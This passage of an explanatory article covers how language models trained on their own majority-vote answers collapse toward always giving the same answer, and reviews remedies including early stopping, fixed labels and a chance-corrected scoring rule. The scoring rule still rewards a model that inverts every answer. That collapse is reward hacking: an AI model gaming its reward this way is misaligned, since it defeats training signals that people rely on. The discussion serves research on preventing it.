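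Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model, so these figures only illustrate the formula. But the pattern fits the results of He and colleagues, whose training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In a small network that Ding trained, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. His formula was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse.

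#### Ways to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which Shafayat and colleagues could detect using true answers for 1% of the problems. They also kept training stable by taking all the majority answers from the original model, so that the labels stayed fixed as the model changed, and delayed the collapse by using only the easiest third of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), leaving out the problems with wrong majority answers also stabilised training, but this requires knowing which answers are wrong.

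Another approach subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as Dasgupta and Ghosh did for human graders. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives such a rule for a model that can repeat a task. The model answers a task twice and loses a point if the answers differ. If they match, it answers new, randomly chosen tasks until it gives the same answer again, and earns the number of new tasks it answered minus 1.

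A model that always answers "1" matches itself immediately on the new task, so it earns 0. If half the tasks have the answer "yes" and half "no", the answer of a model that is always right turns up again after two attempts on average, so the model earns 1. Robertson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the work is purely theoretical, and rare answers could require thousands of attempts.

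The rule would remove the reward for giving the same answer every time. But a model that inverted all its answers would score as well as an honest one, as it would under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.
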